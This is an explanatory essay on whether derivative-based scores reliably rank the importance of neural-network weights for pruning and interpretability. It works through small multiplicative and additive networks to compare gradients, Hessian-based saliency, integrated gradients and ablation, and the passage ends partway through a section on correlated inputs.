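# Whether gradients reliably rank the importance of weights in deep networks

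## What a derivative measures and what importance can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody picks the values by hand, so after training nobody knows which weights the outputs depend on. Engineers want to know so they can delete the other weights and run a smaller network, which is called pruning. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know which weights are responsible for a particular behaviour.

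Scoring weights by their derivatives takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every weight. Researchers disagree about whether these scores are reliable. When weights are multiplied together in a chain, the smallest weight has the largest derivative, and some critics conclude that derivatives can't distinguish one part of a network's mechanism from another. The disagreement is partly about the word "importance", which has several meanings that can lead to different rankings even in a network with two weights.

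### A network with two weights

Take a network that receives a number x, multiplies it by w₁ and multiplies the result by w₂:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

Each multiplication in this example is a layer. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) also describes deep networks as stacks of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Real layers multiply by tables of weights, and networks usually apply a nonlinear function between these multiplications, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The parameter vector lists all the weights. Here it is (w₁, w₂), and for the rest of this example w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so an input of 1 gives an output of 6.

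The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on examples with known answers. The loss used here is squared error, defined here as half the square of the residual, which is the output minus the target. If the output for x = 1 is 6 and the target is 5, the residual is 1 and the loss is 0.5. If the target is 6, the loss is zero.

The gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes slightly. The output rises three times as fast as w₁, because w₂ triples whatever reaches it, and twice as fast as w₂. The gradient of the output is (3, 2), so the smaller weight, w₁, has the larger entry.

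A network with several outputs or several examples has one such gradient for each output on each example. Stacked as rows, these gradients form the Jacobian, J. For the inputs 1 and 2, the rows are (3, 2) and (6, 4). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss, g, is the sum of the rows, each multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with that output. With squared error that rate is the residual, so g = Jᵀr, where r is the list of residuals and Jᵀ is J with its rows turned into columns. For the single example x = 1, g is (3, 2) if the target is 5 and (0, 0) if the target is 6, although the network depends on its weights equally in both cases.

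The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry h_jk is the rate at which the loss gradient for weight j changes as weight k changes. Diagonal entries give the curvature of the loss along a single weight, and the others measure how two weights interact. With a target of 5, the rows of H are (9, 7) and (7, 4).

### Sensitivity, removal and credit

If importance means how much a small change in a weight shifts the output, w₁ matters more than w₂. An error of 0.01 in w₁ shifts the output by 0.03, and the same error in w₂ shifts it by 0.02. The gradient measures this sensitivity directly.

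Someone who wants to delete a weight needs to know instead what changes without it. Ablation measures this by setting the weight to zero or another reference value. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, and with a target of 5 the loss goes from 0.5 to 12.5, so the two weights tie. *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) calls this change in loss natural importance. It defines the natural importance of any set of weights as the loss after replacing them with reference values, minus the loss before. Zero is the usual reference value, but the paper also considers the values that the weights had before training. Suppose both weights started at 1. Putting w₁ back to 1 raises the loss by 1.5, and putting w₂ back raises it by 4, so changing only the reference value makes w₂ more important than w₁.

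Credit is different again. The output is 6, and one can ask how much of it each weight contributed. The effects of removal cannot be the answer, since each removal takes away all 6 and together they claim 12. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, divide the output without counting any of it twice. The original method assigns credit to input features such as pixels, but the formula works equally well for weights. Start at a reference vector w′, move in a straight line to the actual weights w, and add up the gradients on the way:

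credit of weight j = (w_j − w′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂w_j at the point w′ + α(w − w′) dα

With a reference of (0, 0), the gradient a fraction α of the way along the path is (3α, 2α). Its average is (1.5, 1), and multiplying each component by its weight gives shares of 3 and 3. These add up to 6, the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference. The shares always add up to this difference, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

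Integrated gradients use a path from a baseline to the input to handle saturation, where a small change has almost no effect although a large one would. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope, so integrated gradients give x the full credit of 1.

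Assigning credit still requires choosing a convention. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to the 1. The Shapley method gives each input half, because it switches the inputs on one after another, in every possible order, and averages their effects. Under ablation, both would be indispensable, since setting either to zero reduces the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either the integrated-gradients division or the Shapley one.

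Ranking weights, as all of these measures do, is a different task from finding which weights work together. If we put a copy of the two-weight network beside the original, with weights w₃ = 2 and w₄ = 3 and its own input z, the gradients of the outputs are 3, 2, 3 and 2 when both inputs are 1. Sorting by gradient then places w₁ next to w₃, which belongs to the copy. Each pair is a mechanism, meaning a part of the computation that the combined network uses on some inputs and that can be removed on others without effect. The way derivatives vary across inputs gives a clue to this grouping. When z is zero, the derivatives for w₃ and w₄ both vanish, while the other two don't change. A single score per weight, averaged over many inputs, loses that clue. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats the search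 for modules as a separate problem with its own metric.

### From one expansion to four scores

Most derivative scores come from the same approximation. Change the weights by a vector δ, and the loss changes by

ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The term gᵀδ multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's change and adds up the results. The other term does the same for every pair of weights, using the entries of H. This is a Taylor expansion cut off after the second-order terms, and it is accurate when δ is small. Deleting a weight is usually not a small change. It moves the weight all the way to zero, so δ_j = −w_j, and for a single deletion the expansion becomes

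ΔL ≈ −g_j w_j + ½ h_jj w_j²

Each common score uses part of this expansion. *Gradient times weight* is the first-order term, though its sign convention varies, and *curvature saliency* is the second-order term. The raw gradient and the Hessian diagonal leave out the size of the weight, so they describe small changes and do not estimate the effect of deleting the weight. The values for the two-weight network with a target of 5 are as follows.

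| Score | Formula | w₁ = 2 | w₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | g_j | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times weight | g_j w_j | 6 | 6 |
| Hessian diagonal | h_jj | 9 | 4 |
| Curvature saliency | ½ h_jj w_j² | 18 | 18 |
| Ablation to zero | exact ΔL | 12 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients of the output, from zero | see above | 3 | 3 |

*Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) sorts published scores by which terms of the Taylor expansion they keep, and the table shows how much error that choice can cause. The first-order term alone predicts that deleting w₁ will lower the loss by 6, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.5 and squared error cannot be negative. The curvature term alone predicts an increase of 18, which is too high. Their sum, −6 + 18 = 12, is exactly right because the loss in this network is quadratic in either weight when the other is fixed. The sum may not be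 exact in deeper networks with nonlinearities.

A score related to curvature saliency, but quicker to compute, measures how much removing a weight changes the output of its own layer. The score is the squared weight times the sum of the squared inputs that the weight multiplies. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) derives its score from this form, using differences between inputs, and notes that Wanda, another pruning score, has the same structure but uses the inputs themselves. For w₂, which receives an input of 2, the score is 9 · 4 = 36, twice the curvature saliency because this version has no factor of one half.

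### The Hessian at a perfect fit

Second derivatives sound expensive, but under one condition first derivatives are enough to compute them. Write the loss as half the sum of the squared residuals. Differentiating once gives g = Jᵀr. Differentiating again, by the product rule, gives

H = JᵀJ + Σ r_i ∇²f_i

where ∇²f_i is the table of second derivatives of output i. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out this split and note that the remainder disappears when the model fits the data perfectly. In the two-weight network JᵀJ has the rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). The output's own second derivatives are 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so a residual of 1 turns the 6 into a 7. With a target of 6 the residual is zero and H equals JᵀJ exactly. For a fit that is merely good, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous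 Optimization* (2026) bounds the gap: it is at most √m · C · ‖r‖, where m is the number of residuals, C is a cap on the curvature of each one and ‖r‖ is the length of the residual vector.

At a perfect fit, h_jj is the sum of the squared output gradients for weight j, so curvature saliency equals half the sum of (w_j · ∂f_i/∂w_j)² over all outputs and examples. Each term is the square of gradient times weight, with the gradient taken on the output instead of the loss. In the example, this gives ½ · 6² = 18. A first-order score on the loss is zero at that point, but the squared output gradients still carry information.

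The matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4) has a flat direction that can't be identified from its diagonal entries, 9 and 4, alone. Raising w₁ by two small steps and lowering w₂ by three leaves the output unchanged to first order. The forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* explains that with N weights and k training examples, each with one output, there are in general at least N − k directions that leave the outputs unchanged, and more when some rows of the Jacobian depend on others. The rows (3, 2) and (6, 4) are parallel, so adding the second example does not remove the flat direction.

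The identity depends on the loss being squared error. A commenter under the same post works out the general case, in which the loss's curvature with respect to the outputs sits between Jᵀ and J, and warns that plain JᵀJ can be wrong for other losses even at a minimum. The version with this middle factor is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. The identity also requires a perfect fit, which Bushnaq and colleagues guarantee by defining a "behavioral loss", the squared difference between a modified network's outputs and those of the original. The original network has zero behavioral loss, so the identity holds there, up to a constant factor, however badly the network does its job. However, the score then measures departure from the network's present behaviour, including its mistakes.

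The Fisher information matrix, which comes from statistics, leads to the same approximation of the Hessian. To compute it, we treat the network's output as a probability distribution over possible answers, draw an answer, and take the gradient of its log-probability. We then multiply every pair of entries in that gradient to form a matrix, and average the matrices over many draws. For squared error, the distribution is a Gaussian centered on the output. If its variance is 1, the average squared residual of the drawn answers is also 1, and the Fisher information equals JᵀJ whatever the recorded targets are. It equals the Hessian at a perfect fit and omits the remainder elsewhere. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, it equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, as *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) also shows.

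Many programs replace the drawn answers with the recorded ones and call the result the empirical Fisher. Its diagonal is convenient to compute because it is the sum of squared loss gradients, one per example. In the two-weight network, the empirical Fisher is zero everywhere at a target of 6, although the true curvatures are 9 and 4. At a target of 3, its diagonal is nine times too large. Kunstner and colleagues argue that it does not generally capture second-order information, and *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called it "at best, a questionable choice" as a measure of curvature. A "Fisher" score in the pruning literature may be based on either version, so readers should check which one is used.

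### The price of exact removal

Researchers estimate the effect of deleting a weight because deleting weights one at a time and measuring each result takes too long. Testing n parts of a network on p examples takes n · p evaluations. The digit-reading network in *Optimal Brain Damage* by LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989) had 2,578 free weights and about 9,300 training examples, so testing every weight once would have taken about 24 million evaluations, and pruning needs many such rounds. Modern computers can easily do that many evaluations of a network that small, but networks have also grown.

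Measuring the importance of groups of weights is harder, because no computer could test every group. Those 2,578 weights form about 3.3 million pairs and 2²⁵⁷⁸ subsets, a number with 777 digits. Li and colleagues describe exact pruning as a combinatorially hard problem of subset selection. A group's importance also can't be found by adding up the effects of deleting each weight alone. With a target of 6, deleting w₁, w₂ or both raises the loss by 18, so the sum overestimates the joint effect. When one weight backs up another, the sum underestimates it, because deleting either weight alone seems harmless but the network needs at least one of them.

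The computation needed for gradients hardly depends on how many weights one wants to score. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient calls. The exact Shapley method runs through n! orderings. The Hessian diagonal takes an intermediate amount of computation. LeCun and colleagues used a further approximation to calculate it layer by layer, which took about as much work as computing a gradient. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) found the diagonal less straightforward to compute efficiently in later software and estimated it from random vectors, with ten draws on each of 1,000 small batches of data.

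### The scores of 1988 and 1989

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) defined the relevance of a unit, a node that the weights connect, as the error without it minus the error with it. To avoid testing every removal, they imagined a gate α on each unit's output, equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 after removal. They estimated relevance as −∂E/∂α at α = 1, where E is the error. This estimate is linear because it assumes that the error keeps changing at its initial rate until the gate reaches 0. They noted that the same procedure could work on single connections. A gate on weight w_j gives exactly −g_j w_j, so gradient times weight is, up to sign, their score applied to weights.

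In one small test, the network needed only one of its four inputs. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, whereas the estimated increase was 0.46. The estimate was more than ten times too small, but it still ranked that input far above the other three.

Mozer and Smolensky also found that gradients vanish when a network fits its data well. One network had a hidden unit for a general rule, covering fifteen cases, and another for a single exception. With squared error, the estimated importance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. This ranking was wrong because the network had learned the fifteen cases so well that their gradients were almost zero. Mozer and Smolensky then switched to absolute error for scoring, because its slope does not shrink as the error does, and got 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

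A year later, LeCun and colleagues turned the same difficulty to their advantage by assuming that training had converged, so the gradient was zero and the first-order term dropped out. They also assumed that the loss was nearly quadratic, so terms beyond second order were negligible. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, ignoring interactions between weights, because the full matrix, with 6.5 million entries, was impractical to compute. This left ½ h_jj w_j², the curvature saliency, which they used to challenge the habit of equating a weight's importance with its magnitude.

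Neglecting the interactions between weights is the boldest of these steps. For the two-weight network at a perfect fit, the saliencies predict that deleting both weights will increase the loss by 18 + 18 = 36, double the true figure. Including the off-diagonal entries makes the prediction worse, raising it to 72, because the loss is no longer quadratic when both weights change. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* objects to the diagonal assumption. Its successor method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full inverse Hessian, which also determines how to adjust the surviving weights. The diagonal score is still used, however. *S³* (2026) extends it to blocks of weights by summing ½ h_jj w_j² over each block, but still ignores interactions within the block.

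## A product of weights worked through

In the two-weight network, the smaller weight had the larger gradient. A LessWrong user who writes as tailcalled built an objection to derivatives on this fact. LessWrong is an online forum, and the objection stands in a collection of short posts and comments under the heading *If a tree falls in the forest*. It concerns a network with no inputs and one output, which is the product of its weights:

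g(w) = w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ

Tailcalled pictures this as a single path through a larger network, on which each layer multiplies the signal by one more weight. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the product of all the other factors, so

∂g/∂w_j = g / w_j

Since g is the same for every weight, the gradient ranks positive weights by 1/w_j, and the smallest weight scores highest. Tailcalled thinks a weight's contribution should "obviously" be proportional to the weight itself. If so, the gradient ranks the weights in exactly the wrong order, and a random ranking would be better.

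Tailcalled meant the example to help settle how to explain a network's output by splitting its weights into parts and ranking the parts. Treating all the weights as one part gives a complete but trivial explanation, that the network does what it does because of its weights. The eigenvectors of the Hessian looked like better parts because they interact with one another as little as possible. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For the Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Tailcalled planned to rank the eigenvectors by a projection onto each one instead of by eigenvalue.

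The product counts against this plan because the Hessian mostly follows from the Jacobian, which here has a single row, the reversed gradient. In the comment, Tailcalled is pessimistic that derivatives can "meaningfully separate the actual mechanisms of the network", but still accepts that they can help find small changes that make a network behave better.

The claim that derivatives rank weights in the wrong order needs a different test from the claim that they therefore cannot show which weights work together.

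### Three weights and their scores

In this example, w = (0.5, 1, 4), so g = 2. For the scores that depend on a loss, the loss is half the squared error with a target of 2, which the network fits perfectly.

| Score | w₁ = 0.5 | w₂ = 1 | w₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hessian diagonal of the loss | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times weight, on the output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
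| Curvature saliency | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablation to zero: fall in output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablation to zero: rise in loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients of the output, from zero | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The fall in output is g and the rise in loss is ½g², and these happen to be equal because g = 2.

Tailcalled is right about the gradient. The Hessian diagonal is worse because, at a perfect fit, it is the square of the gradient, so w₁'s lead over w₃ grows from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64. Both still measure sensitivity correctly. Raising the output by 0.1 takes an increase of 0.025 in w₁, 0.05 in w₂ or 0.2 in w₃, so the smallest weight, w₁, is the one to adjust. Tailcalled allows this marginal use of the gradient.

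All the other scores tie, and they tie for the same reason. Put one of Mozer and Smolensky's gates, α_j, on each weight. The output becomes

(0.5α₁) · (1α₂) · (4α₃) = 2α₁α₂α₃

The formula no longer contains the individual sizes of the weights. Ablation to zero closes one gate. Gradient times weight is the slope of the output as one gate starts to close. Integrated gradients from zero open all the gates together, and the Shapley method opens them one after another in every order. The three gates play identical parts in the formula, so each of these methods gives the weight of 4 the same score as the weight of 0.5, whether or not it uses derivatives. If the larger weight should count as contributing more, then ablation to zero is wrong too.

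Curvature saliency is exact here, because the loss is again quadratic in each weight when the others are fixed, and at a perfect fit there is no first-order term to leave out. With w₂ and w₃ held at 1 and 4, the output is 4w₁ and the loss is

½(4w₁ − 2)² = 8(w₁ − 0.5)²

Moving w₁ from 0.5 to zero therefore raises the loss by 8 · 0.5² = 2. The loss is 2(w₂ − 1)² when only w₂ varies and ⅛(w₃ − 4)² when only w₃ varies, and both equal 2 at zero. Adding ReLUs between the layers would not change these results, because no intermediate value is negative.

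### What it means for a weight to be absent

The intuition that bigger weights contribute more works well for sums. If a network adds up its weights, a weight of 4 contributes 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, which doesn't change what the others contribute. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that for additive models like this, gradient times input equals the effect of removal for every set of inputs. The same algebra holds for weights.

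Setting one weight in a product to 0 makes the whole product 0, while setting it to 1 passes the signal through that link unchanged. We can therefore treat an absent weight as a weight of 1. Replacing w₁ by 1 raises the output from 2 to 4, so w₁ contributes −2. Replacing w₂ changes nothing, so w₂ contributes 0. Replacing w₃ lowers the output from 2 to 0.5, so w₃ contributes 1.5. These contributions rise with the size of the weight.

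A first-order estimate finds the same numbers. Multiply each gradient by the weight's distance from 1, and the results are 4 · (−0.5) = −2, 2 · 0 = 0 and 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. These are the derivatives that ranked the weights in reverse. What changed is the step by which one multiplies them:

- If every weight loses the same amount, say 0.1, the output falls by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, and the smallest weight comes first.
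- If every weight loses the same proportion, say 10%, the output falls by 0.2 each time.
- If every weight moves to the same positive value, the contribution increases with the weight.

To divide credit instead, we need a path from the reference values to the actual weights. One choice is to let each weight be w_i^t, with t running from 0, where every weight is 1, to 1, where the weights have their actual values. The output on the way is 2^t. Adding up gradient times movement along this path gives

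share of w_j = ∫₀¹ (2^t / w_j^t) · (w_j^t · ln w_j) dt = ln w_j / ln 2

which is the base-2 logarithm of the weight. The shares are −1, 0 and 2. A factor of 4 doubles the signal twice, a factor of 0.5 halves it once, and a factor of 1 does neither. The shares add up to 1, the difference between the actual output and the output of 1 at the reference.

Banks meet the same problem when a forecast of loan losses turns out wrong, because such a forecast multiplies the probability of default by the amount outstanding and the fraction lost. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, divide the error among the factors with a formula called the logarithmic mean Divisia index. Written for weights, with a prime marking the reference values, it is

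share of w_j = (g − g′) / (ln g − ln g′) · ln(w_j / w_j′)

With g = 2, g′ = 1 and every w_j′ = 1, this again gives −1, 0 and 2. Their paper also illustrates why one cannot simply swap the factors in one at a time, since the result depends on the order. A model predicts a price of 2 and sales of 16 units, while the true values are 1 and 10, so it predicts revenue of 32 instead of 10, an error of 22. Correcting the price first assigns 16 of the error to price and 6 to volume. Correcting the volume first assigns 10 to price and 12 to volume, so volume now has the larger share. The Shapley division averages the two orders and gives 13 and 9, and the logarithmic formula gives nearly the same, 13.1 and 8.9.

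Ordinary integrated gradients follow a straight line, which gives shares of −1.25, 0 and 2.25 from a reference of (1, 1, 1). The order is the same as on the curved path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) covers functions that, like a product, are linear in each variable when the others stay fixed. It proves that the straight line and the Shapley method always give the same shares for these functions, and that no other division meets a short list of conditions. One condition is that the shares must not depend on the units or zero point used to measure a variable. The logarithmic path violates the zero-point requirement, because a ratio such as 4 to 1 makes sense only if zero is fixed.

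Changing the reference value moves the shares much further than changing the path, which moves them by 0.25. The logarithmic formula can't use a reference of exactly zero, because ln 0 is undefined, so Mei and Lin replace zero with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁵. With that reference for all three weights, the shares are 0.65, 0.66 and 0.69. They are still in order of size but nearly equal, and they approach 2/3 each as the reference shrinks. The disagreement between tailcalled and the tied scores is therefore largely about which reference value should represent an absent weight.

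A reference of 1 has serious drawbacks in a real network. A weight of exactly 1 gets no credit, although deleting it would make the chain's output zero. The logarithmic path doesn't work for negative weights, which every trained network has. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero, because the shares then divide the output itself, and in this network zero fits that advice better than 1 does. The main problem is that a real layer multiplies each signal by a weight and then adds the results together. Setting a weight to zero removes its term from the sum, whereas setting it to 1 could turn a very weak connection into a strong one. A whole layer would pass its input on unchanged if its weight matrix had 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, so the neutral value would differ from weight to weight.

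For some questions neither number is right. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, take the reference values from another checkpoint, a saved copy of the same network at a different stage of training. They mix the two copies, weight by weight, according to

θ* = θ_b + α ⊙ (θ_s − θ_b)

where θ_b and θ_s are the two parameter vectors, α holds one mixing fraction per weight and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose an earlier copy of the chain had the weights (0.5, 0.5, 4) and an output of 1. Only w₂ has changed since, so w₂ gets the whole credit for the rise to 2. This is the sensible answer if one wants to know what further training did, and it has nothing to do with which weight is largest.

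Choosing a baseline is no easier for activations, the values that units inside a network pass on. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety group Apollo Research that defends integrated gradients, considers zero and the average over the data. With zero, it is unclear how to treat biases, the constants that layers add. The average does not carry over from one layer to the next, because a layer's average output is generally not its output at the average input. The group acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose.

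In a comment, tailcalled demands contributions strictly proportional to the weights, but none of these references yields them. Proportional shares of the output would be 0.18, 0.36 and 1.45. These shares would change if someone doubled w₁ and halved w₃, even though the network would still compute the same function.

### Deleting one weight and adjusting another

For single deletions, multiplying the gradient by the weight is enough to correct the reversed order. It is not enough when several weights change together. Optimal Brain Surgeon, for example, picks its adjustments to the surviving weights with a quadratic model of the loss. At the perfect fit, the Hessian of the three-weight chain comes from the single Jacobian row (4, 2, 0.5), so the model is

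ΔL ≈ ½(4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 0.5δ₃)²

Deleting w₁ means δ₁ = −0.5, which contributes −2 to the bracket. Raising w₂ by 1 adds 2, so the bracket becomes zero and the model predicts zero loss. But the actual network now has weights (0, 2, 4), so its output is zero and its loss is 2. No value of w₂ could reduce this loss, because the output is a product of the weights and w₁ is zero.

A rise of 1 in w₂ also appears to make up for losing w₃, and a rise of 0.5 in w₁ appears to make up for losing w₂. The model thus predicts that deleting any one of the three weights adds no loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist for this matrix. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry. When w₁ is deleted, this spreads the adjustment across the other two weights, with w₂ rising by about 0.94 and w₃ by about 0.24, but the predicted loss stays close to zero.

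The compensation does work for small changes. Lower w₁ by a fraction s and raise w₂ by the same fraction, and the output is

2(1 − s)(1 + s) = 2(1 − s²)

so the loss is 2s⁴. At s = 0.1 it is 0.0002, at s = 0.5 it is 0.125, and at s = 1, where w₁ is gone, it is 2. A quadratic model has no fourth-power term, so along this direction it predicts zero all the way.

Compare a network that adds instead of multiplying, with the output

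h = 4u₁ + 2u₂ + 0.5u₃

and weights u = (0.5, 1, 4). Its output is 6. If the target is 6 too, this network has the same gradient and the same loss Hessian as the chain. But here, deleting u₁ and raising u₂ by 1 leaves the output at exactly 6. Optimal Brain Surgeon is right about the sum and wrong about the product, and nothing in the gradient or the Hessian at that point could have told it which of the two it was dealing with. The second derivatives of the output do differ. For w₁ and w₂ the mixed derivative is 4 in the chain, and for u₁ and u₂ it is 0 in the sum. A perfect fit removes this information from the loss Hessian, since the residual that multiplies it is zero.

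In real layers, many weights feed the same unit and can often replace one another. The harm the error does in practice depends on how often the quadratic model substitutes one weight for another in the same product.

### Counting the same output several times

To remove a mechanism, one usually has to change many weights at once. Some methods therefore split the whole parameter vector into parameter components. Each component is a vector with one entry per weight, the components add up to the network's weights, and each is a candidate mechanism. In a chain that does one job, the natural component is the entire vector w. The first-order estimate of the effect of subtracting it is the sum of gradient times weight over all its entries:

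Σ w_j · (g / w_j) = n · g

The true drop is g, because the output goes from g to zero. For the three weights, the estimate is 6 and the true drop is 2. For a chain of ten weights, the estimate would be ten times the true drop, whatever the sizes of the weights.

If all the weights shrink by a fraction s, the output is g(1 − s)ⁿ. It falls at the rate n · g at first, because every factor is shrinking, then more slowly as less signal remains. A 1% reduction in the weights lowers the output by 0.0594, close to the estimated 0.06. A 10% reduction lowers it by 0.54 against an estimated 0.6, and full removal lowers it by 2 against an estimated 6. The quadratic model of the loss squares this threefold overestimate, so for full removal it predicts a rise of ½(n · g)² = 18, nine times the true rise of 2.

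The overcount also occurs in networks that are not single chains. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove that gradient times weight obeys a conservation law in networks whose units are linear or use ReLU. At each hidden unit, the scores of the incoming weights, including the bias, add up to the same total as the scores of the outgoing weights. If the network has no biases, each layer's scores for a single output add up to that output, so a component that covers every layer gets an estimate equal to the output times the number of layers.

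Sun and Sundararajan give an example from accounting. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the quantity times the price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Averaging each derivative along the straight line between the initial and final values, then multiplying by the change, gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

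Integrated gradients correct the overcount in the chain in the same way, giving three shares of 2/3 that add up to the output of 2. However, deleting any single weight lowers the output by 2, so no share now matches the effect of a single deletion. As *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* points out, when variables interact, a method that gives each variable one number must fail on either single or joint removals. This applies equally to scores from exact ablation and scores from derivatives.

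A commenter on Apollo Research's post would give up completeness, the requirement that shares add up to the total, and sees no sensible way to achieve it. A reply defends completeness, arguing that unbounded scores hardly deserve to be called attributions. The commenter is right when the goal is to choose one weight to delete from the chain, because complete shares understate the damage threefold. Without completeness, though, the effect of a component that spans the chain would be overestimated threefold.

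Arora and colleagues warn that gradient-based attribution can be an unreliable approximation of causal interventions, which are experiments that change part of a network and record the result. The chain is an odd example of this, because gradient times weight gives the exact effect of setting any one weight to zero, but its sum over all n weights is n times the effect of setting them all to zero.

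### Two paths side by side

A single chain has only one mechanism, so it cannot test whether derivatives separate mechanisms. For that, take two chains with separate inputs and add their outputs:

f = x₁a₁a₂ + x₂b₁b₂

Let a = (2, 2) and b = (0.1, 10). When both inputs are 1, the a path contributes 4 and the b path contributes 1, so the output is 5.

| Score at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | a₁ = 2 | a₂ = 2 | b₁ = 0.1 | b₂ = 10 |
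|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times weight | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation to zero: fall in output | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The raw gradient ranks b₁ first and b₂ last, although they are factors in the same product. Ranking by size, as tailcalled's intuition suggests, makes the opposite mistake of putting b₂ first, although deleting b₂ changes the output by 1 and deleting either of the smaller a weights changes it by 4. Gradient times weight matches the effect of ablation exactly.

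Even a correct ranking doesn't identify the paths. Identifying them requires looking at how the derivatives change from one input to another, as with the two-weight network and its copy. A co-writer of Apollo Research's post makes a similar point about activations. On a single example, the direction that mattered is trivially the direction of the activations themselves, so finding reusable parts takes many examples.

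For an arbitrary input, the row of the Jacobian is (2x₁, 2x₁, 10x₂, 0.1x₂). Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The average gradient is then zero for every weight, because positive and negative examples cancel. Apollo Research avoids such cancellation by averaging squares and taking the root. JᵀJ avoids it too, since it multiplies the derivatives in pairs before averaging. Write E for an average over inputs. The entries that link an a weight to a b weight all contain the factor E[x₁x₂], which is zero, and the averaged matrix is

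| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The matrix has one block for each path. Its two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues point along (2, 2, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 8, and (0, 0, 10, 0.1), with eigenvalue 100.01, so each involves the weights of only one path. The diagonal entries, 4, 4, 100 and 0.01, still rank b₁ first and b₂ last. Derivatives can therefore group weights correctly while ranking them badly, so tailcalled's inference from bad ranking to failed separation does not hold in general.

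Part of the worry about eigenvectors still holds, however. Removing the b path means subtracting the component (0, 0, 0.1, 10), which is almost at right angles to the path's eigenvector, (0, 0, 10, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.02. The path is sensitive mostly to b₁, while the component consists mostly of b₂. This mismatch distorts a ranking by projection. Projecting the parameter vector onto the two eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1, gives 2.83 for the a path and 0.20 for the b path, a ratio of 14 to 1, although the ratio of their contributions is 4 to 1. With a = (1, 1) and b = (0.05, 40), the b path contributes twice as much as the a path, but its projection is 0.1, compared with 1.41 for the a path.

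Dividing each entry of JᵀJ by the square root of the product of the two diagonal entries in its row and column removes the uneven sizes. The entry for b₁ and b₂ becomes 1/√(100 · 0.01) = 1, the entry for a₁ and a₂ is also 1, and the entries between the paths remain 0. This normalized matrix measures only how closely two derivatives vary together across inputs, and in this network it doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights.

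### Correlated inputs, equal eigenvalues and shared weights

The clean split relied on E[x₁x₂] = 0. Suppose the inputs still take the values +1 and −1 but agree 75% of the time, so that E[x₁x₂] = 0.5. The leading eigenvector now has entries of about 0.11 for both a₁ and a₂, 0.99 for b₁ and 0.01 for b₂. Grouping weights by their largest entries would put b₁ with both a weights before adding its actual partner, b₂. The normalized matrix separates the paths better, with entries of 1 within each path and 0.5 between them.

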